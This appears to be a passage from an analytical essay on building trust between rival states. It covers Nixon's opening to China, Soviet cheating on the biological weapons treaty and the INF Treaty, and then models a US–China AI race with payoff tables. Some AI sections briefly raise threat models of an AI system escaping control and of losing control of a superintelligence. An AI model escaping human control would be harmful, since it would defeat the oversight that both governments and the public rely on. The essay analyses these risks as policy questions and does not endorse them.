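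The record broadly supports the view that the Soviet threat moved China towards talks with the United States. China ignored signals of interest from Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, during the most radical phase of the Cultural Revolution, when it could hardly conduct a foreign policy. Its attitude began to change in late 1968, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia alarmed Mao, though calmer conditions at home may explain part of the change. The Soviet threat gave both governments a motive to seek an understanding, but it also increased China's suspicion of Washington in the autumn of 1969, and Nixon still had to convince Mao that he was not on Moscow's side.

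The most famous explanation for why Nixon could open relations with China is his anti-communist record. Mansfield said that "only a Republican, perhaps only a Nixon" could have made the break with past policy "and gotten away with it". *Donald Trump's Nixon Moment That Wasn't* (Wright, 2026) traces the remark to *U.S. News & World Report*, and the Wilson Center dates the interview to December 1971. The White House had already been spreading the idea for months. In the April telephone call, Nixon said he hoped Kissinger had told a *Newsweek* reporter that "no Democrat could have done it", and added that "the hawks trust me". Kissinger assured him that he had made the point. Nixon was less confident about the wider public. A day earlier, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute, he had told an aide that the China initiative "doesn't help us with folks".

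Much of the evidence suggests that a Democrat could have gone to China too. When Senator J. William Fulbright proposed a public discussion of better relations with China in 1964, he received 12,000 letters, most of them favourable. Mansfield had called for an end to China's isolation and still won re-election in 1970 with more than 60% of the vote. Zhou invited him to China in April 1971, before inviting Nixon, who arranged for the senator to go second. The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker found that the White House was alarmed that someone else might reach Beijing first. Some conservatives also objected despite Nixon's record. The conservative writer William F. Buckley condemned the visit, and Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, was furious about the vote at the United Nations.

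Still, a senator could visit Beijing without promising to abandon an ally. Republicans had blamed Harry Truman for "losing" China in 1949, and they might well have attacked a Democratic president for making the promises that Kissinger made. Nixon's reputation as a hawk may therefore have made the opening easier without being necessary to it. He also avoided the hardest test of that reputation, because the communiqué needed no vote in Congress and he planned to break relations with Taiwan only after his re-election.

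There is even less evidence that Nixon's hawkish record helped him in Beijing. Kissinger told him that the Chinese would not have thought him worth dealing with if he had given in on Vietnam, but Kissinger was flattering his employer. Chen Yi had thought that Washington might accept high-level talks because Nixon needed China against the Soviet Union. Mao told Nixon that he preferred to deal with rightists, but by then he had already decided to receive him. The evidence does not show that Nixon's reputation hurt him much either. In 1969 Mao and Zhou feared that Washington would join forces with Moscow, and they would have had reason to fear this under a dovish president too.

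Secrecy let Kissinger make promises on Taiwan that would have caused an uproar in Washington, and it let both sides withdraw without embarrassment if the talks failed. These benefits support Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's preference for private channels. But in 1969 private messages took so long that China prepared for war while Nixon was trying to reassure it. Kissinger's October message about the destroyers took five weeks to reach Zhou, and the public announcement that the patrol would end arrived first. Private channels were useful for bargaining once each side knew that the other wanted to talk, but they were a poor way to establish that.

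The wording on Taiwan allowed each government to sign without giving up its position, which fear of Moscow, however strong, could not have done. It worked partly because Nixon had already told Zhou more in private than the communiqué included. The wording was also easy to misread. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XVII* records Taiwan's ambassador asking Kissinger why the United States had stopped challenging Beijing's claim to govern all China, and Kissinger answering that it had not stopped.

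All four conditions were present at once, so the case cannot prove that any one of them was necessary. The evidence is strongest for the Soviet threat and the wording. Mao would have had little reason to deal with Washington if he had not faced the Soviet threat, and without that wording the two sides could not have issued a joint statement on the issue that divided them most.

### What the opening left undone

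Nixon resigned in 1974, before he could establish diplomatic relations as Kissinger had suggested he would. His successor, Gerald Ford, could not break with Taiwan without angering the Republican right. By October 1975 relations had cooled so much that the Chinese refused another intelligence briefing, even though their quarrel with Moscow continued. The United States did not recognize the People's Republic until 1979, under Jimmy Carter, a Democrat whom Kreps and colleagues count as a dove. Nixon had made that step easier for him.

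The communiqué also postponed the Taiwan question. Kissinger hoped that peaceful "evolution" would gradually unite the island with the mainland. In February 1972 Zhou complained to Nixon about Peng Ming-min, a campaigner for Taiwanese independence who had escaped to the West and obtained an American visa. Peng later returned and ran for president of Taiwan, and China reacted to the campaign with missile launches and naval manoeuvres during the 1995–96 crisis.

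### A shared danger in place of a shared enemy

Commentators returned to Nixon when Donald Trump sought better relations with Xi Jinping. Browne (2025) wrote in *The US made three bets on China. All backfired* that shared hostility to the Soviet Union had brought the United States and China together in the 1970s, and described the trade truce of October 2025 as a tactical pause between long-term antagonists. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Wright, who worked in the Biden administration, argued that Nixon had gone there for help against Moscow, while Trump had exchanged a policy of competition for a personal bond with Xi. Wright thought that Republican hawks kept quiet because Trump had cowed them. If so, their silence is not an example of the hawk's advantage, because Trump had not persuaded them.

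Others think the original opening was a mistake. Browne recalls that Nixon himself later feared he "may have created a Frankenstein", and a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, warned Trump against repeating Nixon's "misconception" that a richer China would be a friendlier one. This criticism blames Nixon for too much, because his purpose was to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union, and most of the trade and investment that strengthened China came under later presidents.

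The United States and China no longer have a common enemy of that kind. They may have a common danger, since an AI system that escapes control or helps terrorists to build a weapon could harm both. To see how this could help, suppose that a race by either state causes an accident that does 2 units of damage to each. For a trustworthy state, the original payoffs become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
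|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 4 | −2 |
| **It races** | 1 | −1 |

The trust threshold falls from 50% to 25%, as it did with the shared enemy. The danger could also change what an untrustworthy state wants. Its payoff from exploiting its rival would fall from 4 to 2, below the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so it too would prefer restraint. Moscow could make a separate deal with one side, whereas no such deal is possible with an accident. In September 1969, the Soviet premier flew to Beijing to discuss a border settlement, and Zhou hoped the meeting would put pressure on Washington.

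The nuclear talks of the same period are a partial precedent. Nixon signed SALT I with the Soviet Union three months after his visit to China. Fear of nuclear war gave both sides a reason to agree, but the opening to China had also put pressure on Moscow, so fear of a common disaster was not the only motive there either.

In other respects, a shared danger gives rivals less reason to cooperate than a shared enemy does. Washington wanted China to be strong enough to resist the Soviet Union, so Kissinger could give Ye military secrets. Neither government has a similar reason to want its rival to be strong in AI, and some lessons about controlling advanced models might also help the rival build better ones. The Soviet threat was also easier to believe in, because Kissinger could count the divisions on the border. Officials can reasonably disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. If they put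 the chance of the accident in the example at 10%, the expected damage is only 0.2, the trust threshold is about 45%, and an untrustworthy state still prefers to exploit its rival.

A shared danger from AI can encourage restraint only if each government believes that its own programme could cause the disaster. Suppose instead that both are sure a race by the rival would cause an accident, but that their own engineers would prevent one at home. A trustworthy state that races while its rival holds back would again get 3, and the threshold would return to 50%. The Soviet threat to China, by contrast, did not depend on what China thought of its own army.

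## Biological weapons and intermediate-range missiles: two agreements under hawkish presidents

In the year he eased trade with China, Nixon also renounced biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. He did so on 25 November 1969, without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning these weapons while secretly expanding its own programme. In 1987, Ronald Reagan signed a treaty with Moscow on intermediate-range missiles, and both sides destroyed the missiles they had promised to. Nixon and Reagan had both made their names as anti-communists, so a hawkish reputation cannot explain why the missile treaty worked and the biological weapons treaty didn't.

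### A weapon Nixon could do without

Nixon's decision followed a review of chemical and biological policy. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he said that there had been no such review in over 15 years and that the programmes "lacked definition and direction". In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. According to *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology), the United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years but kept researching defences against biological attack.

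Washington had good reasons to think it would lose little by giving up biological weapons. They are hard to use, because the weather can ruin an attack, the victims take days to fall ill, and an epidemic may reach the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Poorer states without nuclear weapons might have copied American methods, so Washington stood to gain if nobody developed biological weapons.

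The same reasons made the renunciation weak evidence of good intentions. In Kydd's terms, a hostile United States could have made the same gesture, because it would have lost little by giving up a weapon it did not need. It did give something up, though, since the American programme had just produced usable weapons after 25 years of work.

Until then, governments had always negotiated over biological and chemical weapons together. Britain, which had also given up its biological programme, proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Moscow opposed the idea at first and changed its position in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring these weapons. It has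 no inspections. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The programme behind the signature

The Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, which dated from the 1920s, as it signed the convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. American and Soviet scientists had previously bred germs by selecting the deadliest and hardiest strains, the weapons expert Milton Leitenberg told the U.S. House of Representatives in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Zilinskas (2016) describes the new programme as driven by genetic engineering, which the Soviets hoped would create bacteria and viruses more useful in war than any found in nature.

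Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, managed a top-secret programme code-named Ferment. According to CISSM, its purpose was to develop disease-causing strains that had never existed in nature.

The promise of the new science was one of Moscow's motives. Another may have been that Soviet leaders did not believe Nixon. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme together, found that American operatives had spread false stories of a secret US programme that continued after 1969. Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed these stories. One channel for such disinformation was Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who secretly worked for the FBI and the CIA.

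A simple calculation shows how much harm one such report could do. Suppose Moscow thought there was a 50% chance that the United States would really give up biological weapons. An honest American government would announce a renunciation with probability 0.9, and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, to hide its secret work. The announcement should then raise Moscow's belief only to 60%. If a trusted spy now reports a secret programme, and such a report is five times as likely when the programme exists, the belief falls to 23%, less than half its level before Nixon's announcement.

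The evidence for this explanation is limited. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say only that the disinformation "may have led" to the expansion of the anthrax programme, not of the whole effort in genetic engineering. Soviet public statements reveal little about what the leaders believed, because Moscow had been falsely accusing the United States of germ attacks since 1949, most famously during the Korean War. A frightened government could also have refused to sign the convention. Moscow signed it and cheated, as the deterrence model would predict, although a frightened government might have done the same to conceal its response.

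The Soviet government never publicly admitted the programme. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed tainted meat. The programme had run in breach of the convention for two decades by the time Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the breach in 1992.

### When honest and secret work look alike

Research is "dual-use" when it can serve both civilian and military ends. Vaccine laboratories and weapons laboratories both grow dangerous microbes and study how they overcome the body's defences. The convention permits research for protective purposes, so even a visitor who saw the equipment might not know what it was for.

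Whether a hostile state cheats depends on its chance of getting caught. Suppose a secret programme is worth 3 to the state if it stays hidden and −6 if it is discovered. If the chance of discovery is 80%, as it might be at a missile factory with foreign inspectors at the gate, cheating is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 6 = −4.2. If the chance is 10%, as it might be in a laboratory, cheating is worth 2.1. The state will cheat whenever the chance of discovery is below one-third.

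An honest state also cannot easily prove that it has stopped. The United States destroyed its stockpile and converted its facilities, but a suspicious Soviet official could reply that the scientists had moved elsewhere. When the valuable thing is knowledge, as in much AI research, a rival needs some way of learning what the experts are doing now, as well as confirmation that any stockpile is gone.

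### Reagan before Reykjavik

An agreement on missiles looked unlikely in the early 1980s, even though missiles are much harder to hide than biological weapons. Reagan had gone into politics as an anti-communist after fighting communist influence in Hollywood. In 1976 he ran against Gerald Ford as a critic of détente, and at his first press conference as president he called it a "one-way street", as Goldfien recounts.

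The missiles had ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had deployed a new one, the SS-20, which threatened Western Europe. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) responded in 1979 by deciding to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles there. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first of these missiles arrived in 1983 and did not return until March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power.

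Reagan's administration accused Moscow of violating earlier arms treaties. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) describes how some officials saw even Soviet compliance as a cover for cheating. Allan Krass, a verification expert, said at the time that under such assumptions inspection could never produce trust, only demands for more inspection. Reagan himself wrote that the new Soviet leader was "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals".

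Gorbachev's view of the rivalry resembled the spiral model. He and his advisers thought that Soviet forces built for attack had given the West real cause for fear. In November 1985 he met Reagan in Geneva, where each promised not to seek military superiority. The following January he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Washington rejected the proposal, and Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev described his outstretched hand as "left suspended in mid-air".

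At the 1986 Stockholm talks on military activity in Europe, Gorbachev then made a more specific concession by agreeing to unprecedented on-site inspections. He did so despite opposition from the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of "state treason".

In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Reagan would not give up testing his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned shield against missiles. But Gorbachev went home saying he could work with Reagan. He now distinguished Reagan, whose aims he thought were peaceful, from the hawks in Washington, who he believed wanted SDI so that they could strike first.

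Gorbachev also had practical reasons to deal with Reagan. Nixon met Gorbachev in July 1986 and advised him not to wait for a more dovish president. Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Goldfien takes this remark as evidence that a rival may value an elected hawk, but Gorbachev wrote it just after Reagan died in 2004, and tributes to the recently dead are usually kind.

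### The treaty and its inspectors

In 1987 Gorbachev made three concessions that made a treaty possible. In February he stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles. In June he accepted inspections of the sites where each side made and stored them. In July he agreed to eliminate them in Asia as well as Europe, along with a class of shorter-range missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December.

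By the deadline of June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side told the other how many it had and where they were. Inspectors checked this information, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could return at short notice to look for hidden ones. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah.

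Reagan summed up his approach with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". Wheeler and his colleagues think that the INF Treaty depended on trust that came before verification. They argue that Gorbachev would not have accepted inspection unless he had begun to trust Reagan, because accepting it exposed him to harm. Some people believe instead that verification makes trust unnecessary, and Barack Obama's officials defended the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in this way.

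They describe two ways Gorbachev made himself vulnerable. Reagan might have been insincere and exploited Soviet openness, or he might have been sincere but unable to deliver, since his party had lost the Senate in 1986 and his administration was caught up in the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. If the negotiations had failed, Gorbachev would have had nothing to show the hardliners at home.

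The scholars Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka object that people who truly trust each other feel little or no vulnerability. Wheeler and his colleagues reply that this may be true of old allies such as Britain and the United States, but that a leader in a new relationship can see the risk and accept it.

A more serious objection is that Gorbachev risked very little, because the Soviet Union kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. Wheeler and colleagues answer that leaders disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and that Akhromeyev certainly thought the danger was real. But the size of the risk affects how much trust Gorbachev needed. If the Soviet Union stood to lose 0.2 from American cheating and gain 1 from a successful treaty, the trust threshold was 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, which a leader could reach without a high opinion of Reagan's character.

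The objection therefore weakens the claim that the treaty needed a great deal of personal trust, but inspections could not have removed all vulnerability. Inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone but could not guarantee that the other government would refrain from building different weapons, or that it would still want the treaty ten years later. Wheeler and his colleagues also accept that trust was not enough, because without strict inspections neither leader could have won over the officials at home who still suspected the other side.

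### Which Americans changed their minds

Kydd's study of American opinion found that trust in the Soviet Union grew in response to costly signals. According to Walsh's summary in *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (2007), Soviet proposals in 1985 to stop nuclear tests and missile deployments had little effect, but opinion moved when Moscow accepted the American demand to eliminate all intermediate-range missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan, cut its army and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

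Kydd sampled a wide range of politicians, commentators and newspapers, but policymakers did not all change their views together. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, used American archives to trace how officials judged nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, including Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988.

Reagan was the first of the leading officials to change his mind. After Geneva, he already thought Gorbachev was a different kind of Soviet leader, and he refused when some officials wanted to dismiss one of Gorbachev's arms proposals as a publicity stunt. Bowen dates the real change in Reagan's assessment to 1987. In Moscow in 1988, Reagan said that calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire" belonged to another era. Public opinion had changed too, and at the time of the Washington summit, twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favourably as unfavourably.

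The INF Treaty did not reduce the Soviet Union's large advantage over NATO in tanks and troops in Europe, which remained a major source of fear. On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men without waiting for an agreement. He also promised to withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. To get the plan past his colleagues in Moscow, he had outlined it without giving the numbers.

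The announcement took the CIA by surprise. According to an intelligence estimate issued six days earlier, Gorbachev had not yet changed the basic elements of Soviet defence policy. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's Soviet analysis, told senators that his office had struggled to get others to consider a cut of even 50,000 to 60,000 troops. He said "we would have been told we were crazy" if the office had predicted half a million.

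Reagan took the cuts as further proof of Gorbachev's sincerity, but President-elect George H. W. Bush did not. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, understood that the cuts were a serious gesture and that the Soviet military disliked them, but they still doubted that Soviet aims had changed. In January 1989, Scowcroft said he thought Gorbachev wanted to make trouble within the Western alliance through a "peace offensive". In May, Bush said that a new relationship had to be earned because "promises are never enough".

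Scowcroft's doubts were partly about what the weak Soviet economy meant. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that Moscow's aims have changed, and that a sincere government would have an 80% chance of cutting 500,000 troops. If a hostile government would have only a 5% chance of doing so, the cuts should raise the official's belief that Moscow's aims have changed to 87%. But a hostile government that badly needed to save money might have a 50% chance of making the same cuts, to recover its strength and compete again later. The official's belief should then rise only to 41%. Reagan and Scowcroft could therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same troop cuts.

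Bush also worried that Gorbachev might not last. According to Bowen, American officials recognised Soviet gestures as sincere when they saw a leader risking his position by defying the military or the party. But a leader can take such a large risk that his rival stops relying on him. In the example, an official who was 87% sure that Gorbachev meant well, but thought hardliners had an even chance of overthrowing him, would put the chance of a well-meaning government in Moscow a few years later at only about 44%.

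| Soviet act | American reaction |
|---|---|
| Proposal to abolish nuclear weapons, January 1986 | Washington rejected it |
| Acceptance of the INF Treaty and its inspections, 1987 | Reagan's view of Gorbachev changed; the CIA still saw no basic change in defence policy |
| Announcement of troop cuts, December 1988 | Reagan thought Gorbachev sincere; Bush and Scowcroft did not believe Soviet aims had changed |
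| Troop withdrawals under way, October 1989 | US intelligence confirmed that Gorbachev was keeping his word, but noted that most of the changes made military sense |
| Restraint in Eastern Europe and the Malta summit, late 1989 | Bush began to change his mind |

In a September 1989 directive, Bush's government still called for changes in the Soviet armed forces that Moscow could reverse only "at great cost". Bush began to revise his view in December, when he met Gorbachev at Malta. By then most of the communist governments in Eastern Europe had lost power, and the Soviet Union had not intervened to save them. This restraint was a far greater sacrifice than any earlier Soviet gesture, because Moscow was giving up the territory it had dominated since 1945. It is hard to separate the effect of that sacrifice on Bush from the effect of the meeting itself.

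Even then, the United States agreed to reshape NATO in ways that would reassure Moscow but offered little economic aid, which Gorbachev arguably needed more. Walsh explains this by distinguishing what officials believed from what they wanted. Hawks and doves who see the same evidence should gradually come to agree about a rival's aims, but they may still disagree about whether to spend money helping it. The Democrats who controlled Congress favoured more generous aid, but Bush blocked it.

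### Weakness, pressure and trust

Economic decline seems to have made concessions attractive to the Soviet Union but not inevitable, although some scholars argue that it left any Soviet leader no choice but to seek agreements. It gave Gorbachev a reason to cut military spending, and Wheeler and his colleagues doubt he could have won support for his policies without it. But the economy was already in trouble when Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, and the policy changed under a new leader. Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, Gorbachev's closest competitors for the leadership in 1985, would probably have continued the confrontation, though nobody can test this.

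Others give the credit to American pressure. Reagan had built up American forces, and many of his officials later said that SDI was a manoeuvre to convince Moscow that it could not win an arms race. Gorbachev would also have had little to bargain for if NATO had not deployed new American missiles in Europe. Yet Moscow first responded to the missiles by leaving the talks. Fear of SDI also does not easily explain why Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on it in February 1987. He may have concluded that Reagan would never give way, or that the shield would not work.

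Pressure also seems to have worked better because Washington held back in other ways. Gorbachev made his concessions in 1986 and 1987 without receiving equivalent ones. Under Osgood's plan, he should have stopped. Wheeler and his colleagues suggest that he continued because Reagan's government did not take advantage of him. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, later listed three rules the government had followed: it did not try to overthrow the Soviet system, it kept arms talks going despite other quarrels, and it did not boast in public when Moscow gave way.

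The argument from personal trust relies heavily on what people said afterwards. In his memoirs, Gorbachev called his April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz a milestone. But at the time he complained to colleagues that Shultz had offered nothing new and was too close to the arms industry, and he accused the American government of "extortion". Two months later, he accepted inspections of missile plants. His trust in Reagan may have survived his disappointment with Shultz, but it cannot have grown as steadily as the memoirs imply.

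These explanations are more compatible than they appear because they answer different questions. Economic weakness and Gorbachev's ideas best explain why he wanted an agreement, and American missiles help explain its terms. His growing confidence in Reagan probably made him more willing to take risks for it. Costly signals explain why many Americans believed him, though the economic weakness that encouraged his concessions also gave Scowcroft a reason to discount them.

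The biological weapons programme makes it hard to say that Gorbachev simply proved himself trustworthy. It continued throughout his years in power, while he was opening missile factories to American inspectors. In October 1989, two months before the Malta summit, Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and revealed how large it was. Historians still disagree about how much Gorbachev knew and whether he could have stopped it. The Soviet Union kept its word where inspectors could check, and Gorbachev's gestures on missiles and troops were good evidence of his intentions in those fields, but they were poor evidence of what was happening in Soviet laboratories.

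### After the signatories had gone

The INF Treaty outlasted both leaders' time in office and the Soviet Union, whose obligations passed to Russia and other successor states. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, ten years after the two sides had destroyed the last of the missiles. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it and made its own accusations. By then American inspectors had no right to visit the factories, so the two governments argued over evidence each had collected on its own.

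The balance of power had changed too. China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the range it banned. Vladimir Putin had complained as early as 2007 that Russia's neighbours could have such weapons while Russia could not. Donald Trump cited China's missiles as well as Russian cheating when he announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

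More trust between Reagan and Gorbachev could not have prevented the missile treaty's end, because their confidence in each other did not pass to their successors and the treaty did not bind any third country. Destroying the missiles meant that either side would need longer to rebuild its arsenal, but both still knew how to build them. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

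## What is different when the technology is AI

When Gorbachev let American inspectors into Soviet missile factories, his country still had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so it would have survived if he had misjudged Reagan's intentions. A government that holds back on advanced AI may have no such reserve if its rival can turn a short lead into lasting dominance. AI work is also harder to observe than missiles, which makes reassurance more difficult. But an AI accident could ruin both rivals, which may give even a hostile government a reason for restraint.

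### Friendly while weak

A state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because stronger rivals can hold back its growth if it shows hostile aims. Yoder therefore expects a hostile rising state to cooperate at first and press its demands later. A peaceful rising state cooperates too, so rivals learn little about a rising state's aims from its cooperation.

Suppose a hostile state could take 2 units of value from its rival today, after which the rival would contain it and it would gain nothing more. If it waits ten years and the rival lets it grow, it could take 10. Waiting is the better choice if the state thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival will let it grow. If its power were not going to change, it could take only the same 2 units later, so it would have no reason to hide its hostility.

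In the early 2000s, American observers could not easily tell whether China accepted the international order. It had shown few signs of wanting to overturn that order, but it would have behaved in much the same way if it did want to, because cooperation kept its economy growing. Unfriendly behaviour can be equally hard to read. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not easily tell whether the protectionist United States opposed an open world economy or was simply letting Britain pay for one. China could likewise leave expensive AI safety research to American laboratories without being hostile.

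States usually worry about the future conduct of a weaker, growing power. With AI, they could also have reason to worry about the leader's. The United States is ahead today, but Chinese nuclear weapons limit what it can do with its advantage. If an American laboratory built a system that removed this limit, American power over China would rise suddenly, and Beijing could infer little about Washington's future conduct from its earlier restraint. Yoder also points out that states try to reassure a rival only when the rival could otherwise hurt them. A state with a decisive lead would have nothing to fear from its rival, and so no reason to keep reassuring it.

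### Could anything short of stopping reassure a rival?

Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly than the Trump administration does, to mean AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A pessimist can argue that if the first state to build it would gain a decisive lead, nothing the leading state did short of stopping could reassure its rival. The leading state's good conduct today would be weak evidence of how it would use such power, and every month of its work would bring that power closer.

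This argument depends on superintelligence giving a decisive lead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) name two conditions for such a lead. Military capability would have to jump, because rivals could match gradual growth or interfere in time. The new system would also have to prevent a nuclear power from retaliating, for example by finding its submarines or shooting down its missiles. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence, and that other analysts expect spies to pass any advantage to rivals before long.

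These doubts are reasonable, but the possibility of a decisive lead can affect a government's choices even if the government thinks it unlikely. In the original illustration, a trustworthy state needed to be 50% sure of its rival before holding back. Now suppose that a state that holds back gets −100 if a racing rival gains a decisive lead, and 0 if the rival races without gaining one. Suppose also that the state could prevent the rival from gaining that lead by racing too.

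| Chance that a racing rival gains a decisive lead | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 20% | 95% |
| 100% | 99% |

A government that is 80% sure of its rival would hold back only while it put the chance of a decisive lead below 3%.

Some concessions would limit what the leader could do later, whatever it wanted. They are an exception to the pessimist's assumption that the leader's conduct today is no guide to its later conduct, though that assumption does hold for gestures a hostile leader could easily copy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance by hacking its data centres or, in the extreme, bombing them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A leader could agree not to bury or fortify its data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet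 Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. The trailing state could then rely on its own ability to stop the project and would need to trust the leader less.

It is uncertain whether this would work. Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could disable a large AI programme. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless.

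Katzke and Futerman dispute another premise, that the dangerous work cannot be separated from the rest and so only a complete stop would help. They argue that a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, and that a state could forgo such a project while still competing for a general lead in technology. Hendrycks and colleagues single out a different activity, fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems would design their own successors without human researchers. Giving that up would be a smaller sacrifice than closing the laboratories, but the rival would need a way to tell forbidden research from permitted research.

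Finally, the argument rests on the assumption that stopping would reassure. A leader that halts keeps its chips and engineers and can start again, and the follower may meanwhile become the state to fear. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and owes 81% of its initial progress to knowledge spreading from the leader. After the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months. Gan took several of the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and does not offer them as estimates. But the model shows how a leader could stay ahead during a limited pause, and why it could not stay ahead during an endless one if the follower kept going.

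The claim that only stopping can reassure a rival is therefore too strong. A concession that leaves the leading state less able to do harm could persuade a rival that would rightly ignore a promise. But the leader would have to make the concession before its lead was decisive, and the state behind may not wait. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk even nuclear war if it saw the other side's AI systems rapidly improving themselves, although officials may dismiss such self-improvement as science fiction until they see it.

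### When racing could ruin both sides

In the earlier example of a shared danger, racing was certain to cause an accident, and even an untrustworthy state then preferred restraint. A disaster that is only possible can have the same effect if it is bad enough. Suppose that racing leads to a disaster with probability 0.2, and that each state gets −10 if it happens. For an untrustworthy state, which would otherwise get 4 for exploiting its rival, doing so is then worth

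0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1.2

This is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so it prefers restraint although its ambitions have not changed. If *q* is the probability of disaster, restraint becomes the better choice when

4(1 − *q*) − 10*q* < 3, that is, when *q* is above 1/14, or about 7%.

The state may still need some trust in its rival. If the rival races and a second racer adds no danger, holding back is worth −2 to the state and racing is worth −1.2. The state's trust threshold is then about 31%, by the earlier formula. But if each racer runs a separate 20% risk of disaster, the chance of disaster when both race is 36%, and racing is worth −2.96. The state then does better to hold back whatever its rival does.

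A fuller model gives similar results. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They vary how bad the catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is and how much the winner gains. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If neither fears it much, both race, and they are most tempted when they are nearly level. In some intermediate cases, both would pause if they trusted each other. In others, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it.

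A bigger prize makes states accept more danger. If exploiting the rival were worth 10 instead of 4, an untrustworthy state would race at any risk of disaster below 35%. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast, they recall, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

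Katzke and Futerman describe how a government could race even if it cared only about survival. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. The shared danger would restrain Washington only if its estimate for China fell below 10%.

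Both governments also have to believe in the danger, and their public positions are poor evidence that they do. Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. A year earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they quote the scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces claims of such an effort almost entirely to American sources. Yet Eddie Wu, who heads the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

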